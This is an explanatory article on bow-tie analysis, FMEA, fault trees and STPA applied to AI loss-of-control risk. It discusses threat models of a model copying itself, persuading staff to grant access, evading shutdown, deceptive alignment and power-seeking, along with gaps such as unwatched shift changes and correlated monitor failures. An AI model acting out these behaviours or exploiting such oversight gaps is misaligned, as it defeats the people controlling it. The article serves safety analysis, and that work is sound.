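# Bow-tie analysis and other safety-industry risk techniques applied to AI hazards

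## Accident models and how they reached AI safety

Bow-tie analysis is a way of diagramming how an accident could happen and what could stop it. The analyst puts the loss of control over some danger at the centre, possible causes on the left, possible harms on the right, and safeguards on the lines between them. Oil and gas companies, airlines and other operators of dangerous equipment use it alongside related techniques such as failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees, risk matrices and safety cases. Researchers have applied some of these techniques to AI since at least 2017. AI safety readers learned about them mainly through the teaching of Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and a review by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

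All of these techniques are used for risk assessment. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) divides it into three steps, taken from the international standard ISO 31000. Assessors identify the risks, analyse their causes, consequences and likelihood, and then evaluate whether each risk is acceptable or requires action.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a language model's ability to help a novice culture a dangerous virus. This ability does no harm until someone uses it. A threat is a cause that could bring about a loss of control, such as a user who disguises a dangerous request as a question about vaccines. The top event is the moment control is lost, which here is when the model gives the user usable instructions. Consequences are the harms that could follow, such as an outbreak. A barrier is a measure that interrupts the path from threat to consequence.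 It is preventive if it acts before the top event, like a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and mitigating if it acts afterward, like a DNA supplier's screening of orders.

Bow-tie terms vary between authors. Koessler and Schuett write "cause" for threat and "control" for barrier. Hendrycks uses "threat" only for a hazard with malicious intent, which includes a saboteur who poisons training data but not a careless data labeller. Bow-tie analysts would call both threats and put them on the left of the diagram.

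Every technique rests on an accident model, a theory of how accidents happen. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis* lists an accident model among the things an analyst must have before starting, "even if only in the mind of the analyst". An analyst who thinks that accidents start with broken parts will list parts and tend to miss accidents that start some other way.

### Risk as a product

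Hendrycks put safety engineering near the start of his 2022 course, Introduction to ML Safety, where a lecture on breaking risk into its components leads into one on accident models. Chapter 4 of his 2024 textbook covers the same ground at more length. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering, though he warns against copying the protocols of one technology onto another. He begins with the classic formula, which assessors apply to each hazard and then add up:

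Risk = probability × severity

A volcano likely to erupt in an uninhabited region poses little risk, and so does a dormant one with a town at its foot. Hendrycks concludes that demonstrating a catastrophic capability in an AI does not by itself establish a high risk. If a model could seize control of critical infrastructure, assessors would still need to know how likely it is to try.

The textbook then adds two factors that describe the people at risk. On a slippery floor, probability depends on how slippery the surface is and severity on how hard it is. Exposure depends on how many people walk across, and vulnerability on how easily their bones break. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had already given a shorter version:

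Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard term covers both severity and prevalence, and the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the formula isn't meant to produce a number. It is more useful for sorting remedies. Hendrycks and Mazeika pair vulnerability with research on robustness, exposure with research on monitoring, and the hazard itself with research on alignment. The textbook applies this to proxy gaming, in which an AI system pursues an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want. The designers can lower exposure by watching for odd behaviour, lower the hazard by limiting the system's power, or lower vulnerability by depending on the system less.

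Both works also divide the product by the ability to cope. When recovery is impossible, the divisor falls to zero and the risk grows without limit. This shows why a permanent catastrophe differs from an ordinary loss, but it makes the formula useless for comparing two permanent catastrophes, because both risks are infinite however much their probabilities differ.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

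The lecture on accident models starts with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), then covers the bow-tie and the Swiss cheese model, which pictures defences as slices with holes. The textbook covers Swiss cheese, the bow-tie and the fault tree, in that order, and omits FMEA from that part of the chapter. FMEA is still worth including because it is the clearest example of reasoning from a system's parts.

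The analyst lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and writes down the ways in which each could fail and the effect of each failure. The analyst then scores every failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, for frequency of occurrence and for difficulty of detection. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes this sequence in its account of safety engineering, ending with a "risk priority number" for each failure. In the standard method that number is the product of the three scores, and the team works down the list from the highest. With invented scores, part of an FMEA for the virology example might look like this:

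| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer filter | Blocks harmless biology questions | Students get no help | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Answer filter | Passes instructions for culturing a dangerous virus | Possible outbreak | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Review team | Falls days behind on flagged conversations | Misuse goes on for days | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 |

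A team that ranked hazards by priority number would address the frustrated students first. But the scores are ranks, and multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 10 counts as two and a half times a severity of 4, whereas an epidemic might be a million times worse than an unanswered homework question. If it is a million times worse and a thousand times rarer, its expected harm is a thousand times greater, yet its priority number is still lower. The formula also limits the score of a rare catastrophe. A failure with severity 10 and occurrence 1 can score at most 100, even if nobody could detect it, while a nuisance scored 4 × 6 × 5 reaches 120.

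A team can get round this by treating every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 as urgent, whatever the product of its scores. But FMEA still assesses each failure separately, on its own row, so it doesn't show the danger of two faults that are harmless alone but disastrous together.

Several groups have adapted FMEA to machine learning. Koessler and Schuett cite Raji and colleagues (2020) and Li and Chignell (2022). A more recent version comes from the self-driving industry. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Seifert, Lopez and colleagues (2025) analyse the process of building a model. They work at the testing company TÜV Rheinland and the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics. They divide the process into eleven steps, beginning with requesting and collecting data. They started from process FMEA, which car manufacturers first used on their production lines, according to the conference slides,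 Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025). The accompanying template, as Torc's *Introducing The ML FMEA* describes it, comes filled in with failure modes and mitigations, so a development team has a draft to challenge from the first day.

It makes sense to analyse steps such as data collection instead of the trained neural network, because people can list the ways those steps go wrong, whereas a network has no parts that break as a valve does. However, the case for the resulting procedure and form rests on plausibility. Showing that they prevent failures would require evidence from teams that had used them, ideally compared with teams that had not.

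### From failed parts to systemic factors

Hendrycks teaches these models but argues that they are not enough. He writes that safety engineers now largely regard them as "overly simplistic and outdated" for complex systems, by which he means systems where people, machines and organisations interact.

His best example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the braking thrusters. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered a landing, and the software cut the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as designed. A careful analyst might still have written "false touchdown signal" in an FMEA, but only after considering the legs and the software together, which the FMEA form doesn't prompt analysts to do.

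Causes can also form a loop, with no first event for an investigator to find. Hendrycks describes a system that ranks advertisements by how many clicks they receive. Advertisements at the top of the page get more clicks because of their position, and a system that underestimates this effect may keep a poor advertisement there indefinitely.

In other cases the specific event hardly matters. If guests at a crowded party keep spilling drinks, hiring a larger room will help more than asking the clumsiest guests to be careful. In AI development, the factors comparable to the crowded room include competitive pressure, the cost of safety measures, weak regulation and an organisation's safety culture. Hendrycks and Mazeika also care about such factors because a field that requires every project to name the failure it would prevent shuts out work whose benefit is real but indirect.

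So the lecture ends with a framework that treats safety as a property of the whole system, and the textbook moves on to normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in certain systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also takes a system-wide view. It defines hazards as conditions of a system that can lead to harm, including the organisational and social practices of those who develop and deploy AI. This definition covers hazards that a list of components leaves out, but it fits badly into a bow-tie because a hazard such as a poor safety culture has no particular moment at which control is lost.

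These arguments show that an analyst who looks only for failed parts will miss hazards. But parts do still fail. If a company's answer filter lets through a recipe it should have blocked, that is a component failure. Hendrycks himself draws a bow-tie for proxy gaming. The review questions on his book's website, under the title *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, connect the diagram to the classic risk formula, with measures on the left lowering the probability of an accident and measures on the right lowering its severity.

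### Koessler and Schuett's selection

Koessler and Schuett came to the subject from risk management. They wanted to show companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks) which established techniques could help them assess catastrophic risks. By this they loosely mean risks of harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They note that much of the material will be obvious to risk managers in other industries. In a 2023 survey that Schuett ran with other colleagues, 98% of 51 experts agreed that these companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training one.

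For their review, Koessler and Schuett started with the list of techniques in another international standard, IEC 31010, and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. The combined list had more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones. They then dropped those that apply only to business risks and those that neglect rare, extreme events. They also dropped methods for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because they could think of no routine task at an AI company that would lead to catastrophe if done badly.

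Koessler and Schuett also excluded many hardware-reliability methods because they assumed that hardware failures matter much less for catastrophic AI risk than for aircraft or reactors. They accepted that most of these methods can be applied to other problems, but doubted that the methods suit systems as complex as AI. Both this exclusion and the one for routine tasks were conditional. The methods would be worth reconsidering if, for example, employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system or developers used one AI system to keep another in check. Developers now use models to monitor other models, so the exclusions are harder to defend than they were in 2023.

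From the remaining techniques, the authors favoured those that deal with interactions between events, bring together people with different knowledge, and help people think about the future. They preferred qualitative techniques because the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is so hard to quantify, but they kept some quantitative ones. The final list contained ten techniques.

| Step | Technique | What the assessors do | Verdict of Koessler and Schuett |
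|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Scenario analysis | Develop possible futures and look for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identify | Fishbone method | Work back from a risk by asking repeatedly how it might occur | Recommended |
| Identify | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analyse | Causal mapping | Draw causes and consequences with their interactions | Recommended |
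| Analyse | Delphi technique | Collect and combine expert judgements | Strongly recommended |
| Analyse | Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how likely contributing events are and how they affect one another | Encouraged |
| Analyse | Bow-tie analysis | Draw causes, consequences and the barriers between them | Recommended |
| Analyse | System-theoretic process analysis | Look for ways in which controls could fail to have their intended effect | Encouraged |
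| Evaluate | Checklists | Answer standard questions about routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluate | Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

The strongest recommendations went to tools for sorting risks, pooling opinions and ranking, none of which represents how an accident unfolds. System-theoretic process analysis, which the authors added from outside the standard because it copes with complex interactions, was only encouraged. The grades are best read as advice on what a company should adopt, based on a survey of methods rather than trials of them.

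In one suggested use, a company preparing to test a model could draw a fishbone diagram of how the model might avoid being shut down. One branch would cover the researchers, whom the model might persuade, and another would cover the test procedure, which might leave nobody watching during a change of shift.

Fault trees and event trees are missing from the list, although Barrett and Baum had proposed both for AI catastrophes in 2017. A fault tree works back from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an event tree works forward through a series of yes-or-no branches. Koessler and Schuett thought both might be too simple on their own because they reduce interacting technical, economic and political influences to a linear sequence of binary events. The objection also applies to the fishbone method, which they describe as a special kind of fault tree, and to the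 bow-tie, which they say can be understood as a fault tree and an event tree together. They kept the bow-tie because it concentrates on controls and can include ongoing practices as well as single events, but they name its simplicity as a major limitation.

They write that the ten techniques, even used together, are "by no means sufficient", and that companies should also run model evaluations, which test an AI system for dangerous capabilities and propensities. In the virology example, a panel of experts can estimate whether the model could guide a novice, and a bow-tie can show what would follow if it did, but the company still has to test the model to find out whether it has the capability.

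## Drawing a bow-tie and putting numbers on it

The bow-tie comes from the chemical industry. The earliest known mention is in Imperial Chemical Industries' notes for a 1979 lecture at the University of Queensland, although some accounts credit Derek Viner, who drew the diagram for students at another Australian college that year. Shell built it into its business practices in the early 1990s, and many companies followed. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) is a handbook on the method from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute. Companies mostly draw bow-ties for major accidents, partly because each diagram takes effort to make and keep current.

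### Building the diagram

Koessler and Schuett sketch a bow-tie for a model that copies itself during or right after training. The copying is the top event, so it goes in the centre.

Next, the analyst can use a fishbone diagram to find the threats. A team writes the unwanted event as the head of a fish and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment, methods and management. Within each category they ask "how might that occur?", then ask it again of every answer until the answers stop being useful. For a failed aircraft tyre, the equipment bone might lead to mismatched tyres, and then to someone who replaced one old tyre with a newer version. For the self-copying model, a bone labelled "staff" might lead to an employee whom the model has persuaded to give it access, and then to a researcher who secretly believes the model is conscious. If the team forgets a category,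 they will miss the causes in it.

Next come the preventive barriers, then the consequences, then the barriers that could limit them. Koessler and Schuett list the barriers on each side as a group, so the rows of this table don't pair them off:

| Threats | Preventive barriers | Top event | Mitigating barriers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can reach its training software | Air gap | The model copies itself | Automated detection of copies | Copies evade the off-switch |
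| The model can reach extra hardware | Multi-party authentication | | Physical access controls | Nobody knows whether all the copies have been found |
| The model persuades people to give it access | | | Incident response plan | Nobody notices |

A finished diagram would put each barrier on the line it interrupts. An air gap, which cuts a machine off from outside networks, does little if the model persuades an employee to connect it. Multi-party authentication helps in that case because the model would have to persuade several people. On the right side, the analyst would also have to continue each line until it reached a harm, because none of the three consequences is one yet.

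The last step is to ask what could weaken each barrier. CCPS and EI call these conditions degradation factors, and Koessler and Schuett call them escalation factors. For example, staff under deadline pressure might approve one another's access requests without reading them. A manager could counter this with spot checks. These don't stop a model from copying itself, so they belong on a side branch attached to the barrier. A barrier on the main line should be effective, independent and auditable. CCPS and EI warn that a diagram crowded with items that don't meet these criteria can give its users "a false sense of security".

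Koessler and Schuett think the bow-tie's focus on controls gives a fuller picture of the actual risk. The diagram is quick to draw and easy to show to managers or auditors, and it can expose a path that nobody has guarded. But it often only records what a team already knew, and its linear form makes it a poor fit for problems such as competition between companies. Some diagrams would also need to be kept secure, since they would show an attacker where the defences are.

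Their other, more ordinary example is users getting round the limits on how much they can query a model, perhaps by opening several accounts or stealing other people's access keys. A company could count how often this happens and how often each barrier stops it. It would have far fewer cases to count for a model that copies itself, and this lack of data is the main difficulty in attaching probabilities to such a diagram.

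### Fault trees and event trees

The left side of a bow-tie is a simplified fault tree, in which causes combine through OR gates, where any one input is enough, and AND gates, where every input must be present. The threats feed into the top event through an OR gate. Each barrier is an implicit AND gate, because the path continues only if a threat reaches the barrier and the barrier fails. Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. One might consist of a persuaded employee and a second approver who signs without checking.

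The right side of a bow-tie is a simplified event tree. An event tree splits at each barrier into one branch where the barrier works and another where it fails, but the bow-tie shows only the branches that lead to a consequence.

CCPS and EI treat the bow-tie as a qualitative tool, but the trees behind it can take numbers. Each barrier gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when it is needed. Then:

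P(top event) = sum over all threats of [P(threat) × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × …]

To get the probability of a consequence, the analyst multiplies the top event's probability by the failure probabilities of the mitigating barriers on the line to that consequence. Adding the threats' probabilities is exact only if no two threats can bring about the top event together. Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently; otherwise, each factor has to be the probability that a barrier fails given that the earlier ones have failed.

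Barrett and Baum drew the first fault trees for an AI takeover in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016; published in a journal in 2017). The trees had no numbers, but Barrett and Baum hoped others would quantify them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a short bow-tie, also without probabilities, with "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" at its centre. Its threats include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. The barriers against them are red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), limits on computing power and interpretability tools. The outcomes on the right range up to a global catastrophe, and the mitigating barriers are internationally coordinated shutdown, human oversight and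 incident response. The lack of numbers matters because, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), descriptive analyses of catastrophic risk are hard to use for deciding which mitigation comes first or where to set a risk threshold.

### A worked example: losing control by 2070

A preprint posted in June 2026 did add the numbers, and it estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. It gives every threat and barrier a low, a most likely and a high value, based on the literature. A computer then applied the formula 1,000 times, each time with values drawn at random from those ranges.

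One threat is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system makes itself more and more capable. The paper gives it a base probability of 0.15 and assumes failure probabilities of 0.6 for sandboxing (confining the system), 0.4 for limits on computing power and model size, and 0.45 for alignment techniques. The path therefore contributes 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 ≈ 0.016.

The table below repeats this for all six threats. Its last two columns are calculated from the preprint's base values and do not appear in the preprint.

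| Threat | Base probability | Barrier failure probabilities | Path if barriers fail independently | Path if barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.016 | 0.060 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| Loss of corrigibility (the AI resists correction) | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.015 | 0.054 |
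| Subverted off-switch | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | 0.124 | 0.377 |

Assuming independence gives a total of 12.4%, close to the published 12.8%, which is slightly higher because several ranges extend further up than down. The arithmetic holds, but the assumption of independence is much weaker. On the deceptive alignment path, the barriers are training the model to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques. A model that deceives its trainers well enough to defeat one of these has a good chance of defeating the others.

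The last column shows the opposite extreme. Two barriers can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so dependence can at most reduce each path to its best barrier. The sum then rises to 0.377, three times the figure for independent barriers. That sum still treats the threats as mutually exclusive, as the preprint does, although an AI system could surely seek power and deceive people at the same time. If the six paths are independent, the chance that at least one leads to loss of control is about 0.32. If a single cause defeats the barriers on every path at once, the chance is about 0.27, because the failures then tend to coincide. These figures aren't forecasts, but they show that an untested assumption can change the answer by a factor of two or three.

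Some barriers also guard against more than one threat, so the 17 preventive barriers on the preprint's diagram include only 11 different ones. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power each guard against three threats. The repetition doesn't change the sum, because no barrier appears twice on one path, but a single failure can weaken three paths at once. The authors acknowledge that correlated failures could make the risk higher than they estimate.

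Independence also explains why the interval is so narrow. When a computer draws dozens of values separately, the high and low ones tend to cancel out. They don't cancel out when they move together. In the paper's sensitivity test, moving only the six base probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top raised the result from 8.2% to 17.9%.

The inputs are also rough estimates. The figure for sandboxing draws on role-playing games in which a person playing a confined AI often persuaded the person guarding it to let it out. The paper says that no source directly gives the range it uses. It also supports its result by pointing to similar expert estimates, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10. But Ord's estimate is among the sources for the inputs, so some agreement was likely from the start.

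The preprint's other main result is an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale. The preprint describes this as the severity if control is lost, and infers that mitigation would limit the damage in most scenarios. However, its formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% probability of losing control, so the score already includes that probability. Without it, the base values give about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences, several of which could follow the same loss of control. On the base values, an average of 1.6 consequences would get past their barriers, with an average severity of about 8.7. The published score is low because loss of control is fairly unlikely in this model, so it isn't evidence that the outcome would be mild if control were lost.

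Even that calculation rests on generous assumptions about the mitigating barriers. The preprint gives human overrides a 45% chance of working after humans have lost control, and Touzet and colleagues also put human oversight on the right of their diagram. Barriers on that side have to work after the top event, but losing control of an AI system may itself be the failure of overrides and oversight.

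### When the holes line up

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model represents protections as slices of cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model illustrates defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that the failure of one is not a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* uses a Swiss cheese diagram in its second update to explain layered safeguards for AI.

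Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail together. Suppose ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but it is still 0.1 if they always fail together, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

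A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several barriers. CCPS and EI give the example of a plant that spends too little on maintenance, which weakens many barriers at once. *Unsafe at any AUC* criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failure is random. That is a fair criticism of anyone who multiplies the layers' failure probabilities without checking that the layers are independent, but the model doesn't require the holes to be random. Tight budgets can open holes in several slices, and an attacker will look for holes that already line up.

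Dung and Mai asked whether AI alignment techniques have such common causes of failure. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, including a sudden jump in capabilities and deception that emerges early in training. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The second is a variant that uses AI ratings, and the third is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions.

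Debate and representation engineering, a more varied pair, did better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the two collude. Representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal activity, so collusion doesn't affect it, though early deception might defeat it. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness the two techniques clearly share is that a model may generalise dangerously from its safety training. This supports their advice to favour research on techniques that fail differently from existing ones, even if those techniques are individually less reliable.

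The analysis is exploratory, as they say. Their judgements come from argument, and their table is inconsistent with their text on whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception. Identifying a shared weakness also isn't enough to determine how strongly two failures correlate, because the correlation depends on how likely the shared condition is.

Measurements of language models suggest that their errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the overlap may not shrink as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Ron, Baudry and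 Monperrus in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program, and many versions had failures in common. The study repeated a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which human programmers working separately produced programs that failed on the same inputs.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured safety barriers directly. Two AI judges screening agents' actions together missed 5.2% of the actions they should have blocked, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When a judge was paired with a fixed set of rules instead, the miss rate was close to what independence would predict. This suggests that a designer can gain more from adding a different kind of barrier than from adding a second copy of the same kind.

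An analyst can also model the dependence. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, in which arrows run from a shared cause to each barrier it affects, and each barrier's failure probability depends on whether the cause is present. They also suggest copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions and specify how strongly the variables move together. Either method could have replaced the preprint's assumption of independence with an explicit estimate of dependence. That estimate would still need evidence, and little exists for barriers against a loss of control.

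### Developers fill in their own bow-ties

Researchers drew most of these examples themselves, but for *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers to draw the diagram. The developers came from different teams working on AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks for users. In an interview of about an hour, each developer filled in one bow-tie for a risk that their team had tried to reduce.

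Many of the barriers limited the agents' autonomy. Fifteen developers had restricted how freely their agents could adapt, for instance by fixing their steps or responses in advance. Eight had limited the tools their agents could use, and seven required a person to approve or revise the agents' actions. Such barriers can be effective, but they remove some of the product's value, and 12 developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and preserving performance.

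Thirteen of the 35 said agents were too new for mature controls to exist. Ten had trouble assessing the risk, often because they lacked realistic test cases or a clear standard for a correct answer. These are counts of what developers at one company mentioned, so they don't measure how often the barriers fail. Because every participant drew a bow-tie, the study can't show whether the diagram helped them notice gaps they would otherwise have missed.

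Nearly half, 17 of the 35, worried that their controls were themselves inconsistent. Many of the controls ran on language models, including agents that check other agents' work. One developer said of such a check that "you are introducing another point of failure". Some teams had also written their access and safety rules as instructions to the agent, so these barriers worked only if the agent they were supposed to restrain followed the instructions.

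## Finding hazards that arise without a failed barrier

A safeguard can work as designed and still help cause an accident. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, during a restart after maintenance. As operators warmed up the reactor, liquid rose too high in a connected vessel, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor burst.

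In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Nancy Leveson (2026) uses the explosion to show what engineers miss if they look only for failures. None of the plant's protections failed until the pressure destroyed the reactor and the vessel beside it. Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is how engineers picture causes. In her slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, she treats bow-ties, dominoes and cheese slices as different drawings of a chain of events in which each leads directly to the next. The dominoes come from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company and in 1931 drew an accident as a row of five falling pieces.

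*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes a steel tank that corrodes when moisture gets in, then bursts, and the fragments injure someone. An engineer who models this as a chain of events will look for an event to remove or a place to put a barrier, such as a drying agent inside the tank or a screen around it. But a flaw in the tank's design isn't an event, so it doesn't appear in the chain. In *Nancy’s White Papers*, Leveson calls bow-ties "the least powerful and least useful" modelling language available.

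This criticism is partly overstated. Leveson describes each event in such a chain as necessary and sufficient for the next. In a bow-tie, several threats can each lead to the top event, so no single threat is necessary, and none is sufficient if the barriers sometimes hold. Analysts can also record poor maintenance as a degradation factor. But they usually ask whether each barrier will work, and at Moerdijk a barrier that worked was part of the danger.

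### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as keeping a system within constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Controllers enforce the constraints by sending commands to a process and receiving feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and it acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state of the process. Accidents happen when the controllers don't enforce the constraints, which can happen because a part is broken or because a process model is wrong.

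The operators at Moerdijk added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. They and the designers also believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used for warming, couldn't react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. STAMP extends the analysis upward to managers who didn't have such changes reviewed and to government inspectors who mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

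Under this model, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than on probability and severity. An analyst therefore doesn't have to invent a probability for an unprecedented event, but also has no number for comparing one risk with another.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that accidents like this are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee and may not be able to see at the time. Tight coupling means that events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Small faults in such a system will sooner or later combine into a large accident. Perrow called these accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system,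 even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity, and he thought societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

An AI developer that accepted Perrow's argument would try to simplify its systems and loosen the coupling. It could hold an agent's code for review before anything else used it, and limit how many agents act on one another's output. If neither step was practical and the possible harm was catastrophic, Perrow's reasoning would be a case against deploying the system.

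Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that seemed to be exceptions. American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. The researchers called them high reliability organizations and attributed their safety to habits such as reporting small errors, training constantly, and letting the person who knew most about a problem take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. An AI company could copy this by letting any engineer who sees an agent misbehaving stop it without waiting for a manager, and by rehearsing such stops.

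The exceptions don't refute Perrow, because a disaster could still happen after a long run without one. The habits may also be hard to transfer to AI development. A carrier crew repeats the same operations thousands of times, whereas an AI developer may replace its model every few months, before staff have learned how it normally behaves. Leveson adds that reliability and safety are different properties. For example, the protection system at Moerdijk reliably closed the line to the flare, which contributed to the accident.

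### A stop command that comes too late

STPA is a hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied it to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They reconstructed the company from regulations, research and the public documents of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumed that it already had restricted environments for its agents, automated monitoring and human review of code. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm, which includes cases where a stop command works but arrives too late.

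The first step in STPA is to list the losses that the company wants to avoid. Carlucci and colleagues chose six:

- intellectual property
- adherence to the company's ethical standards and safety policies
- reputation
- revenue
- legal compliance
- human control over the company's infrastructure and code

These are all losses to the developer. The authors left harm to society outside the analysis, except for noting where the two connect.

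The hazards come next. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, a narrower meaning than "a source of possible harm." The study lists eight. In one, the agent has more permissions than its task requires. In another, it works faster than its overseers can detect and respond to problems. In a third, which the study uses to illustrate the late stop, the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities.

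The analyst then turns each hazard into constraints. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities. If they don't, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit its actions, repair the damage and test the safeguards before restarting it.

The second step is to draw the control structure. Its three controllers are a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The oversight team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a trusted model. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The agent is under their control, but it also controls the codebase by writing code and running commands. Feedback travels from the code and the agent back to the people.

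In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the oversight team's stop command, the results are:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Result for the stop command |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The team doesn't stop an agent that is producing harmful output |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
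| Ended too soon or continued too long | None listed |

A false alarm, as in the second row, can make people less willing to give or obey the next stop command. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed seven commands this way and listed 22 unsafe control actions.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe control action could happen. The analyst considers each part of the control loop: the controller's decision, the feedback it receives, the delivery of the command and the response of the process. A late stop could come from a slow decision, where the team sees the problem but company procedure takes too long, or from slow feedback, where a warning sits in a queue or gets lost among routine alerts. Even a prompt command may not prevent harm if automated systems have already picked up the agent's code.

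The timing can be written as a simple condition. The stop prevents harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm occurs

In the public documents that give a figure, people review a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it finishes. Suppose the reviewer then needs 20 minutes to get a manager's approval for a stop. The stop command comes at least 50 minutes after the interaction finishes, so it can't prevent harm that happens sooner, even if the monitor, the reviewer, the manager and the command all work as designed.

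This breakdown also helps the company choose a remedy. A faster monitor helps little if approval takes most of the time. The company could let reviewers stop an agent on their own authority, as a high reliability organization might. It could also slow the agent down or hold its output until the reviewers catch up. This is one of the constraints in the study, and it would loosen the coupling in Perrow's sense.

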